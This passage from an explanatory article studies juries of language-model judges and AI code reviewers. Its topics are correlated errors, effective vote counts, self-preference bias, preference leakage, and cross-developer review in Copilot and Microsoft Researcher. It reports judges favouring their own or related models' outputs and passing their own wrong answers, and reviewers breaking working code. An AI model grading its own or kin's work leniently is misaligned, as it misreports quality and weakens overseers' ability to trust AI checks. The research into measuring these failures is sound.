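Kohli weighted the judges by their accuracy, which barely changed the results, and also tested two other methods. One, Dawid-Skene weighting, estimates how often each judge confuses one label with another, uses these rates to recalculate the most probable label for each item, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. It needs no answer key, but it assumes that judges err independently for a given true label, so judges that share a mistake make one another look reliable.

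Dawid-Skene weighting lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. The other method used the measured correlations to give less weight to redundant judges. It raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI to 86.2%, even though it used correct labels to estimate the weights. Except on MNLI, the best single judge beat every weighting method.

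### Testing the study

Disputed items explain only part of the correlation between the judges' errors. Kohli drew equal numbers from the items on which people disagreed least, moderately and most, and 36 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong came from the most disputed third. On average, 35% of people had given the jury's "wrong" answer to those 51 items, so some of these failures may be reasonable minority readings. But the effective number of votes rose to only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and it was lowest on RewardBench, whose labels don't come from a poll.

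The count also depends on what the jury is supposed to reproduce. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same three datasets. Measured against the most common human label, the models still provided only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. Li and colleagues also found that 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people, depending on the dataset, would match the full spread of human opinion as closely as the 32 models did.

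Some of Kohli's judges were old by 2026, but newer ones don't seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses from a later version of RewardBench. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their mean phi was 0.56, so the three provided only 1.41 effective votes. Each judge made only about 30 errors, so the phi estimate is rough (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68), but it gives no sign that the correlation is disappearing.

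A more basic limitation is that the formula describes the variance of an average, which does not determine how often a majority is wrong. Suppose two juries, each with three judges, give yes-or-no verdicts on 100 items. In both juries, every judge is wrong on 10 items, and every two judges are both wrong on four.

| Number of items | Jury A | Jury B |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges wrong | 4 | 0 |
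| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 12 |
| Exactly one wrong | 18 | 6 |
| None wrong | 78 | 82 |
| **Vote wrong** | **4** | **12** |

In both juries, phi is 1/3 for every pair of members, there are 1.8 effective votes, and 82 items get a unanimous verdict. Yet Jury A's vote is wrong less often than any of its members, while Jury B's is wrong more often than any of its members. Four of Jury A's unanimous verdicts are wrong, and all of Jury B's are right. Without correct labels, nobody could tell from these counts which jury they had.

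Hossain and colleagues got something like Jury B when they tested models on 300 pairs about safety. The three new models averaged 71% accuracy, but their vote was right only 68% of the time, so two wrong models must often have outvoted a third that was right.

Random errors also raise the effective number of votes. A judge that tossed a coin would have a phi of about 0 with all the others, so adding it would raise the number while contributing only noise. This makes Kohli's comparison with people hard to interpret. He estimates that human panels provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models, but some of this apparent independence may come from careless mistakes. He also simulated the panels by drawing ten labels per item at random from the 100, which treats the annotators as interchangeable and leaves out any habits that a person carries from one item to the next.

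Finally, choosing the best judge requires labelled data. On MNLI, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time and the vote was right 72.0% of the time, so voting would help someone who couldn't tell which judges were better. Qwen3-32B was the best judge on MNLI, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI and RewardBench, so a judge that does well on one task may not do well on another.

### Wrong answers in common

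Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models pick the same option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong, which phi does not capture. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

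Random choice is a weak baseline, because a question with one tempting wrong option would lead even unrelated models to the same mistake. But shared mistakes harm a vote whatever their cause. Accurate models also agreed more on their errors than weaker ones did, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, architecture and size. A developer who picks the strongest models for a jury may therefore be picking the ones with the most similar mistakes.

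The same overlap can exist between a judge and the model it grades. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because mistakes they shared with the key counted as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers counted as incorrect where the key was wrong. A jury corrects for this only if the other members don't share the judge's mistakes.

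*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a vote among 15 models that was less accurate than the best model alone. The models answered 305 legal questions with four options each, so they voted on answers, not on verdicts about someone else's work. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. When models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

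At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen models guessing at random would include a correct answer on 98.7%, so this result doesn't support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively knew the answers. The weaker models also help explain why the vote failed, since accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and all votes counted equally. The vote was almost ten points more accurate than the average model but less accurate than the best four.

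Judges of similar quality can avoid that loss but still gain little. Laddha and colleagues took the five best of 16 models with at most 14 billion parameters and formed all ten possible juries of three. The judges checked solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems against known answers. The juries' accuracy ranged from 88.82% to 89.61%, and the best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, reached 89.55%. The best jury's lead of 0.06 points is within the margin of error, even with nearly 65,000 judgments. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models predicted which of two chatbot replies containing advertising people would prefer. Their vote was also within 0.3 points of the best judge in both test conditions, and a small model trained on human preferences beat the vote in both.

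Different kinds of judges can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Both kinds graded essays, dialogues and other work against lists of criteria, or rubrics. On 84 items that one decision model, Jev, had judged wrongly with high confidence, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. No jury that took the median verdict was significantly more accurate than its best member.

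The judges may make the same errors because of shared training. Rao and Callison-Burch raise another possibility, which they did not test, that the human graders followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions. A strict reader of the rubric would then make the same "errors" as the models. Separate programming teams can likewise make the same mistake when their shared specification omits a requirement. If the missing conventions are the cause, rewriting the instructions would help more than replacing the judges.

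### Juries that helped

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, reports a clearer success. A jury of 21 judges, made up of seven models from different companies with three prompts each, checked labels for 12,726 products. Given a listing and a claim such as "colour: silver", each judge decided whether the text supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't settle it. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.36, so the jury was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Yet no single judge beat the vote, which matched the final labels 95.0% of the time.

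That comparison somewhat favours the vote. A program had created the original labels, and the researchers accepted a label as correct whenever the vote matched it. They sent only the 1,416 disagreements to experts, so a judge that was right when the program and the vote were both wrong would have been marked wrong. But an expert also audited 400 of the accepted labels, and overturned none of the 100 on which all 21 judges had agreed and 12 of the 300 on which they had not.

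Several differences from Kohli's study could explain the better result. The listing given to the judge contained the answer, whereas Kohli's items often depended on a disputed reading. The researchers could compare the jury's verdicts with the program's label, and experts settled the conflicts. Varying the models also helped more than varying the prompts. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

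Accuracy also matters when choosing members. The vote beat every member of Verga and colleagues' jury on Natural Questions, where the members were nearly equal in accuracy, but it lost to the best member in the Colombian test, where they were very unequal. Among avionics programs, too, one outstanding version usually did better than the vote.

A jury needs more than equally accurate judges if the strongest ones duplicate one another's verdicts. Li and colleagues started with juries of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with models that ranked in or near the lower half. The best replacements raised the vote's accuracy on every dataset in the study, by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The researchers found these replacements by using an answer key to search through thousands of juries, so some of the gain may be luck. Hossain and colleagues got mixed results from adding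 five small open-weight models to six frontier models. The vote's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5% on RewardBench and from 67.3% to 71.3% on the safety pairs, but the three newest models alone reached 93.3% on RewardBench.

Some reported gains depend on the baseline. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that a vote across models agreed better with human coders than the average individual model did, by 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A developer who knew which model was best might have gained less from voting.

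### Checking a jury before relying on it

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common rule for juries of three: treat a unanimous verdict as high-confidence and a two-to-one split as medium-confidence. The rule ranks the verdicts sensibly but gives no error rate for either, and the rate can differ greatly between tasks. A developer can measure it with a labelled sample:

1. Draw items at random from those the jury will judge, and ask people to label them without seeing the verdicts. Kohli's estimates of the effective number of votes settled down after 200 to 300 items.
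2. Compute phi for each pair of judges and the effective number of votes. A high phi identifies judges that largely duplicate each other and shows whether more judges of the same kind are worth paying for.
3. Compare the vote with the best member. Use half the sample to choose that member and the other half for the comparison, since the winner on any one sample has probably had some luck.
4. Record the error rate of the verdicts at each level of agreement, separately for "acceptable" and "not acceptable".

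The sample has to include unanimous verdicts. Reviewing only the disagreements takes less work, but it misses every case in which all the judges give the same wrong answer. If the vote is no better than the best single judge, the developer can use that judge's verdict and keep one or two others to flag items for human review.

The effective number of votes also matters when a developer uses a jury to compare two systems. If ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs of responses, they produce 1,000 votes but not 1,000 independent observations. The correct significance test counts each pair once, because adding judges does not add pairs. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of this size and, for one category of prompts, found a significant difference in 79% of them when they counted every vote separately and in 52% when they counted each pair once.

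The developer can then decide how far to trust unanimous verdicts from their measured error rate and their number in the sample. Suppose that the judges are unanimous on 150 of 300 labelled items and wrong on six of those 150. The measured error rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 8%. If a system can tolerate errors in only 1% of the verdicts it accepts automatically, this jury's unanimous verdicts are not reliable enough. Finding no errors in 100 unanimous verdicts, as in the Amazon audit, is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 unanimous verdicts without an error. The developer has to repeat the check whenever the judges, the instructions or the kind of work changes.

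## Checking judges for self-preference

A jury's error rate on a labelled sample is an average over all the authors whose work it judged, so it can hide a judge's leniency towards one author, such as itself. Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs, or those of related models, higher than their quality warrants.

A judge that often picks its own answers doesn't necessarily have this bias, because three other things can produce the same result:

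- The judge's own answer may really be better.
- The judge may share the author's mistake. A model that gets the century rule for leap years wrong will accept the same mistake from any author, including itself.
- The judge may favour a style, such as long answers with headings, whoever wrote them.

### Measuring the bias item by item

Telling these apart requires a standard of quality that doesn't come from the judge, such as an answer key, unit tests or human labels. Suppose three judges each compare their own answers with a rival's on 100 questions where exactly one of the two answers is right, and each judge picks its own answer 60 times.

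| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer right | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Of these, judge picks its own | 60 | 36 | 45 |
| Rival's answer right | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Of these, judge picks its own | 0 | 24 | 15 |

Judge A's 60% is fully justified, but Judge B's is not, because its own answer was right only 40 times. Judge C's total matches the number of times its own answer was right, but 15 of its picks were wrong, so comparing totals would not reveal these errors.

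Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, express the overall bias as

bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − m),

where a is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is right, u is the share of its wrong answers that it picks, and m is the share of its right answers that it picks. For Judge B this is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.20. For Judge C it is zero, because the unearned wins and the rejected right answers cancel out.

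The harm comes from u, but a high u can also mean that the judge finds the questions hard and picks wrong answers no matter which model wrote them. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replace the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and repeat the comparison. If Judge B picks the substitute in 21 of the 60 cases, its rate falls from 40% to 35%, so only five percentage points can be attributed to self-preference. If the substitute makes the same mistake as the original, the comparison also removes the effect of shared mistakes.

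Two wrong answers can still differ in style, so *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. The study used four families of open-weight models and 9,312 judgments. No judge rated its own outputs, but each rated those of related models. Support was the share of comparisons won, counting ties as half. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% support and other families' answers 46%, an apparent bias of 16 points. The other three judges also favored Qwen's answers, giving them 54.4%, so the Qwen judge added only 7.6 points. The Yi judge appeared unbiased because it supported Yi's answers about as often as other families' answers. But it gave Yi's weaker answers 49.7% support, also 7.6 points more than the 42.1% they received from the other judges.

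With this method, judges from all four model families favoured models from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Controlling for blind human verdicts on a subset of the answers did not reduce the effect.

### Recognising a text or finding it familiar

Early research tested whether judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and another, without being told who wrote them. For any two of the models, their average confidence in their own summaries added up to more than 1, so at least one of them must have overrated its own.

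GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text, the models' preference for that text rose in line with their ability to recognise it. The researchers treated this as evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues later repeated the summary experiment, using GPT-5 to label quality and adding their substitution control. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 supported their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' inferior summaries. The original preference therefore probably reflected difficulty in judging the summaries.

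In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Koki Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favor their own text because it has low perplexity, meaning that the model assigns it high probability. This explanation doesn't require judges to recognize their own text. The researchers compared eight models with human judges and found that the models gave higher ratings to low-perplexity text whether or not they had written it. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice the probability to each token of a related model's answer as to each token of an unrelated model's answer. Accounting for this difference reduced their estimate of the family effect by 61%. But Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that self-preference was more closely associated with recognition and answer length than with perplexity,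 so the cause remains unsettled.

### Whether the preference is earned

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges on mathematics, exam questions and code, where every answer could be checked. The study looked at comparisons in which only one of the two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer on MATH-500, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model picked it anyway 86% of the time.

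Both figures are possible because the model was rarely wrong. If a model answers 96 of 100 questions correctly, and as judge picks its own answer on all 96 and on 86% of the other four, about 96.5% of those picks are correct. Such a judge may do little harm in a comparison of models, but it would miss about six in seven of its own errors.

Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to this experiment and three others, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent bias, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. Larger Qwen models still showed a clear effect. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0%, 19.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Many of the other models' answers were wrong in a different way, so part of the difference could arise because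 Qwen judged its own wrong answer to be correct. The results were similar, though less precise, when the researchers compared only responses that gave the same wrong answer.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models checking answers to questions about medical images favoured their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong. A general preference for their own outputs would not explain that difference, so the finding gives more reason to suspect shared mistakes.

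### Similar models and students of the judge

A judge can also favour models from other companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025), nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The researchers used a multiple-choice version of the questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Two models counted as similar if they chose the same answers, including the same wrong ones, more often than their accuracies would predict.

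Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this correlation, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After they controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on the multiple-choice version Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama scored 51%.

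Without an answer key, a judge has to rely on its own assessment of what is correct, so shared mistakes may explain much of this result. Whatever the cause, the ranking is distorted, and barring judges from grading their own answers does not prevent the distortion.

Training can also link a judge to the model it judges. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges that favour models trained on data generated by the judge itself, its ancestor or descendant, or another member of its family. For the first case, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three models that wrote the answers judge these "students".

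The leakage score compares two judges' verdicts on the same student, a model trained on one judge's output. If GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that student 40%, GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average of the two. The score is the mean of this percentage and the matching one for Gemini and its student. It reached 37.1% for GPT-4o and Gemini on one benchmark but stayed between −1.5% and 2.3% for GPT-4o and Llama. A score near zero doesn't rule out leakage, because the score could also be near zero if both judges favoured both students. Developers often keep their training data secret, so a user may not know that a candidate was trained on a judge's output.

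### How large the effect is in recent studies

Pombal and colleagues had 12 models judge outputs against criteria that a program could also check. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed unrelated models' failures. GPT-5's ratio was 20 on a set of programming problems. On simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two of the 12 judges had a ratio significantly above 1.

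The ratio of 20 is partly due to a small denominator, since GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on code. The ratio generally remained high when the researchers compared outputs of similar difficulty, but GPT-5 may still have overlooked the same faults when judging its programs as when writing them. On HealthBench, a test of medical chat replies, GPT-5 scored itself about four points higher on a 100-point scale than a vote of five judges did, after an adjustment for how severely GPT-5 grades in general.

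Some judges seem to be biased against themselves. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models compare their own answers with others that two separate judges had scored about equally. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured the others, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in both presentation orders 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43% for other models' answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19% and 42%. But the baseline doesn't show whether other judges also liked LongCat's answers or disliked Claude's, so style preferences that judges share may explain some of these differences.

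Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separated the two effects in 21,828 choices from an earlier study, in which five models chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, films and research papers. After adjusting for each author's general appeal and each judge's general liking for model-written text, Żatuchin found that judges favoured their own model's text by only 1.9 points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). Their shared preference for model-written text was much stronger. Every judge preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to human ones, in 77% to 95% of choices, while people chose GPT-4's only 36% of the time. Excluding any one member from a jury of these models would not have changed this preference. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin runs a company with a commercial interest in the question.

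William Guey and Pierre Bougault's study, *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), also found no detectable self-preference. Four mid-tier models accepted verified corrections to their own drafts about as readily as a fresh model did. The study could not exclude effects smaller than about 13 points, so its result is compatible with the family effects that Awuni and colleagues measured.

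### What a related judge does to a vote

Averaged over the four families in Awuni and colleagues' study, an answer received 48.3% support from unrelated judges and 55.1% from related ones. If we treat these as the probabilities that a judge votes for the answer, and three judges vote independently, replacing one unrelated judge with a related one adds a vote for the answer in 6.8% of comparisons. The extra vote changes the outcome only if the other two judges disagree, which happens with probability 2 × 0.483 × 0.517 = 0.499. It therefore changes 0.068 × 0.499 = 3.4% of verdicts.

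With two related members, the answer wins with probability

0.551² + 2 × 0.551 × 0.449 × 0.483 = 0.543,

compared with 0.475 for an unrelated jury. The bias now changes 6.8% of verdicts, as many as if one related judge had decided alone.

The last column of the table shows a different case, in which unrelated judges accept 20% of faulty answers and related judges accept 30%.

| Related members out of three | Answer beats its rival | Jury accepts a faulty answer |
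|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5% | 10.4% |
| 1 | 50.8% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 17.4% |
| 3 | 57.6% | 21.6% |

Judges usually agree more often than independent voters would, which reduces the influence of a single related member. If the other two judges disagreed in only a quarter of comparisons, the related member would change 1.7% of verdicts. But if two related members always vote alike, they decide every verdict and the full 6.8 points remain.

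Even 1.7 points can affect a ranking. Awuni and colleagues report a median gap of 1.09 points between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for chat models. If both candidates have a related model on the jury, the two biases roughly cancel, but a candidate without one is at a disadvantage.

### Excluding related judges and hiding names

Excluding related judges would remove all the bias in this calculation. In practice, exclusion requires knowing which models are related, and it doesn't remove shared mistakes or a shared taste in style. It can also remove the best judge. Chen and colleagues found that models that did well on a task were usually better at judging it, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. A developer can use labelled items to check whether the replacement judge makes more errors than the exclusion prevents.

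Hiding authors' names takes little effort and removes one source of bias. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on one set of news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Żatuchin, 2026) also found that a "self" label alone could shift scores.

The main experiments by Panickssery, Chen and their colleagues found self-preference even though the judge was not told which model wrote each text. Word choice, phrasing and layout can identify an author, much as handwriting can identify a student on an anonymous exam. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that familiar wording raises the score directly, in which case the judge may not need to identify the author at all.

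### Rewriting answers in another style

If judges recognise their own answers by style, changing the style may reduce self-preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this on questions about long stories and articles. Each answer was a multiple-choice option with reasoning. Another model replaced two words in the reasoning of the judge's own answer with synonyms. Judges then recognised their own answers less often and were less likely to pick them when those answers were wrong. The same changes had much less effect on judges comparing other models' answers, so a loss of quality was not the main reason.

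Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Self-preference increased. With little difference in style left, the judges tended to choose the answer they agreed with, which in these cases was their own incorrect one.

Żatuchin reports a better result from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), where rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Rewriting can reduce the bias that comes from style, but the judge will still recognise a conclusion it shares. Developers also have to check that the rewriting hasn't changed the content.

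### Swapping the order and changing the judge's task

Swapping the order of two answers corrects for position bias, which can hide self-preference or be mistaken for it. Researchers usually ask the judge once in each order and record a tie if it picks different answers. In Awuni and colleagues' study, 55.4% of pairs got contradictory verdicts. In Żatuchin's data, position decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices about its own product descriptions and 26% of its choices about other models' descriptions. Llama's own descriptions won 63% of all its choices and 83% of those that position did not decide.

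Swapping the order does not remove self-preference from the remaining verdicts. It can also make self-preference look smaller than it is, because a tie discards any real preference the judge had.

Evidence is mixed on whether asking a judge to reason before its verdict reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, especially in models trained to reason at length. Roytburg and colleagues, using the substitution control, found inconsistent effects, and some Qwen models became more biased. Pombal and colleagues found no benefit from more reasoning effort on simple instructions.

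Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better of two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices as the verdict. In the most biased judges, this reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% compared with scoring each answer separately. Pombal and colleagues, however, found more self-preference in direct comparisons than in separate verdicts, so this method may not work for every task.

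### Correcting scores with labelled items

A developer can also keep a biased judge and correct its scores. This requires separate error rates for the judge's own outputs and for those of other models. Suppose that labelled items show that a judge passes 95% of correct answers, 20% of other models' wrong answers and 30% of its own wrong answers. If it passes 82% of all its own answers, the share that are really correct is

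(0.82 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30) = 80%.

Using the 20% rate for other models' wrong answers would give about 83%.

Strong models give few wrong answers, which makes it hard to measure how often a judge passes them. Roytburg and colleagues had only 20 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-72B on MATH-500. If a judge passes six of 20, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%, which would put the corrected figure in the example between 68% and 84%. The correction also applies only to the average. It can make a comparison between models fairer, but it can't identify which of the judge's own wrong answers were passed. A developer needs to know that when a model reviews individual pieces of code.

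## Asking another developer's model to review the work

In a review, one model does the work and another checks it for faults. Like an acceptance test, a review can reject an answer that every version would give. For example, a reviewer can report that a program dividing by the number of working sensors will crash when none work, even if every other version has the same fault.

However, the work can mislead the reviewer, much as seeing a faulty program led the models in Konstantinou and colleagues' study to write weaker tests. A reviewer may check that each step follows from the last without questioning the assumption behind the first.

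### Stopping when two versions disagree

When an author and a single reviewer disagree, neither has a majority. Engineers faced the same problem in systems with only two programs, and some designed the system to stop instead of choosing between the outputs. Knight and Leveson describe two cases. In the Airbus A310, two programs on separate processors controlled the slats and flaps, the movable parts of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. If their outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew could still fly and land safely using backup procedures. The processors were not synchronised, so the delay was presumably there to ignore brief differences. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways used two programs to control points and signals, and the signals turned red if the programs gave different results.

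Neither system had to work out which program was wrong, because each could take a safe action instead. With disputed code, the safe action is usually to leave it out of the product until someone settles the dispute. The delay does little harm if the code is a new feature, but a lot if it fixes a security hole that attackers are already using. Frequent disagreements would also hold up a lot of work, and model reviewers object far more often than two well-tested programs disagree.

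### Rubber Duck, Critique and Council

In April 2026, GitHub added a reviewer called Rubber Duck to Copilot CLI, a coding agent that developers run from the command line. When a Claude model was doing the work, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reviewed it. In May, GitHub added Claude as a reviewer for GPT models and made GPT-5.5 available as a reviewer for Claude.

Copilot can ask for a review after drafting a plan, after writing complicated code, after writing tests but before running them, or when it gets stuck. The user can also request one at any time. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the reviewer can read the code but not change it. It sorts its objections into blocking issues, non-blocking issues and suggestions, and doesn't comment on style. The main agent then decides what to do about each objection, including the blocking issues.

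GitHub tested the pairing on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult tasks from real software projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Rubber Duck closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 alone. GitHub did not publish the three scores, but it reported that the reviewer raised Sonnet's score by 3.8% on tasks that span at least three files and normally take at least 70 steps. GitHub also says the reviewer tends to help more on difficult tasks like these, so the overall gain was probably less than 3.8 percentage points. That would make the whole gap between the two Claude models less than about five points. The benchmark has 731 public tasks, according to the Center for AI Safety's page *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. If GitHub used all of them, the reviewer probably added at most about 28 solved tasks.

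GitHub reports no test with a second Claude model as the reviewer. Any review might have produced much of the gain, and GPT-5.4 may be better than Sonnet at some of these tasks.

Microsoft uses two other arrangements in Researcher, an agent that writes reports from web pages and a company's own documents. A Microsoft employee posting as gauravanand (2026) described both in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*. In Critique, one model plans the research, searches and writes a draft. A second model checks the sources, the completeness of the report and the evidence for each key claim, then writes the improved version. The system draws on models from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

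On DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks, Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points more than Perplexity Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the study that introduced the benchmark. The post also gives this as a 13.88% improvement, which implies scores of about 57 and 50. This compares two whole products, so it doesn't isolate the reviewer's effect. Researcher with Critique also scored higher than Researcher using a single model, by 3.33 points for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. Microsoft, too, gives no result for a reviewer from the same family as the author. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, may have favoured text that a related model had written or revised.

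Council is closer to a two-version system. A GPT model and a Claude model each write a full report on the same question, and a judge model summarises where the reports agree, where they differ and what appears in only one. The user receives both reports and can choose one or combine them. Microsoft gives no accuracy figures for Council. If both reports contain the same error, the summary will probably list it as a point of agreement.

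### Does it have to be another developer's model?

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, compared models reviewing their own code with models reviewing each other's, a comparison that GitHub and Microsoft left out. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, each wrote programs for 116 programming-contest problems, and each then reviewed both sets. The reviewer could not run anything and had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected one.

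| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Faulty programs fixed | Working programs broken | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| Codex | Codex | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | Codex | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |

Codex got 15 more programs right when it reviewed its own work and 21 more when Claude reviewed it, so about 70% of the improvement from Claude's review did not require a different model. Claude working alone got 106 programs right at $0.23 per task, and no arrangement with review did better.

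Codex's review made Claude's work worse overall. It repaired three of the 10 faulty programs but broke 13 of the 106 working ones, in one case by replacing a working method for finding medians with one that failed. At those rates, a review repairs more programs than it breaks only if more than 29% of the drafts are faulty, and only 9% were. The instructions may have contributed, since they required a finished program every time and had no separate step for deciding whether to change the draft.

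*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gives somewhat more support for mixing developers. The experiment used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors, while two Claude reviews found 64. But on the 29 pieces where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefit may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

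The figure of 85 was also among the best for a mixed pair; other pairings of the same reviews found as few as 67. The program that matched findings to errors relied partly on Korean keywords, but many of Claude's reviews were in English, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings.

A model from another developer also raises its own false alarms. The GPT and Gemini reviewers produced 1,995 findings that matched no planted error. By a rough keyword count, 136 of these were claims that a tool or feature did not exist. The reviewers' training data probably didn't cover those tools and features.

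### What a quarter of a million pull requests can show

Developers and coding agents propose changes to a GitHub project through pull requests, which others can review before anyone merges them. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified about 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents between January 2024 and April 2026. AI products had reviewed 248,641 of them. The product that wrote the pull request also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269 (4,773 had both kinds of review). Hardly any such reviews took place before the spring of 2025.

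Three of the four products that reviewed enough of both kinds wrote more comments on their own product's work:

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request, same product | Comments per pull request, other products |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 |
| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 |
| Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 |

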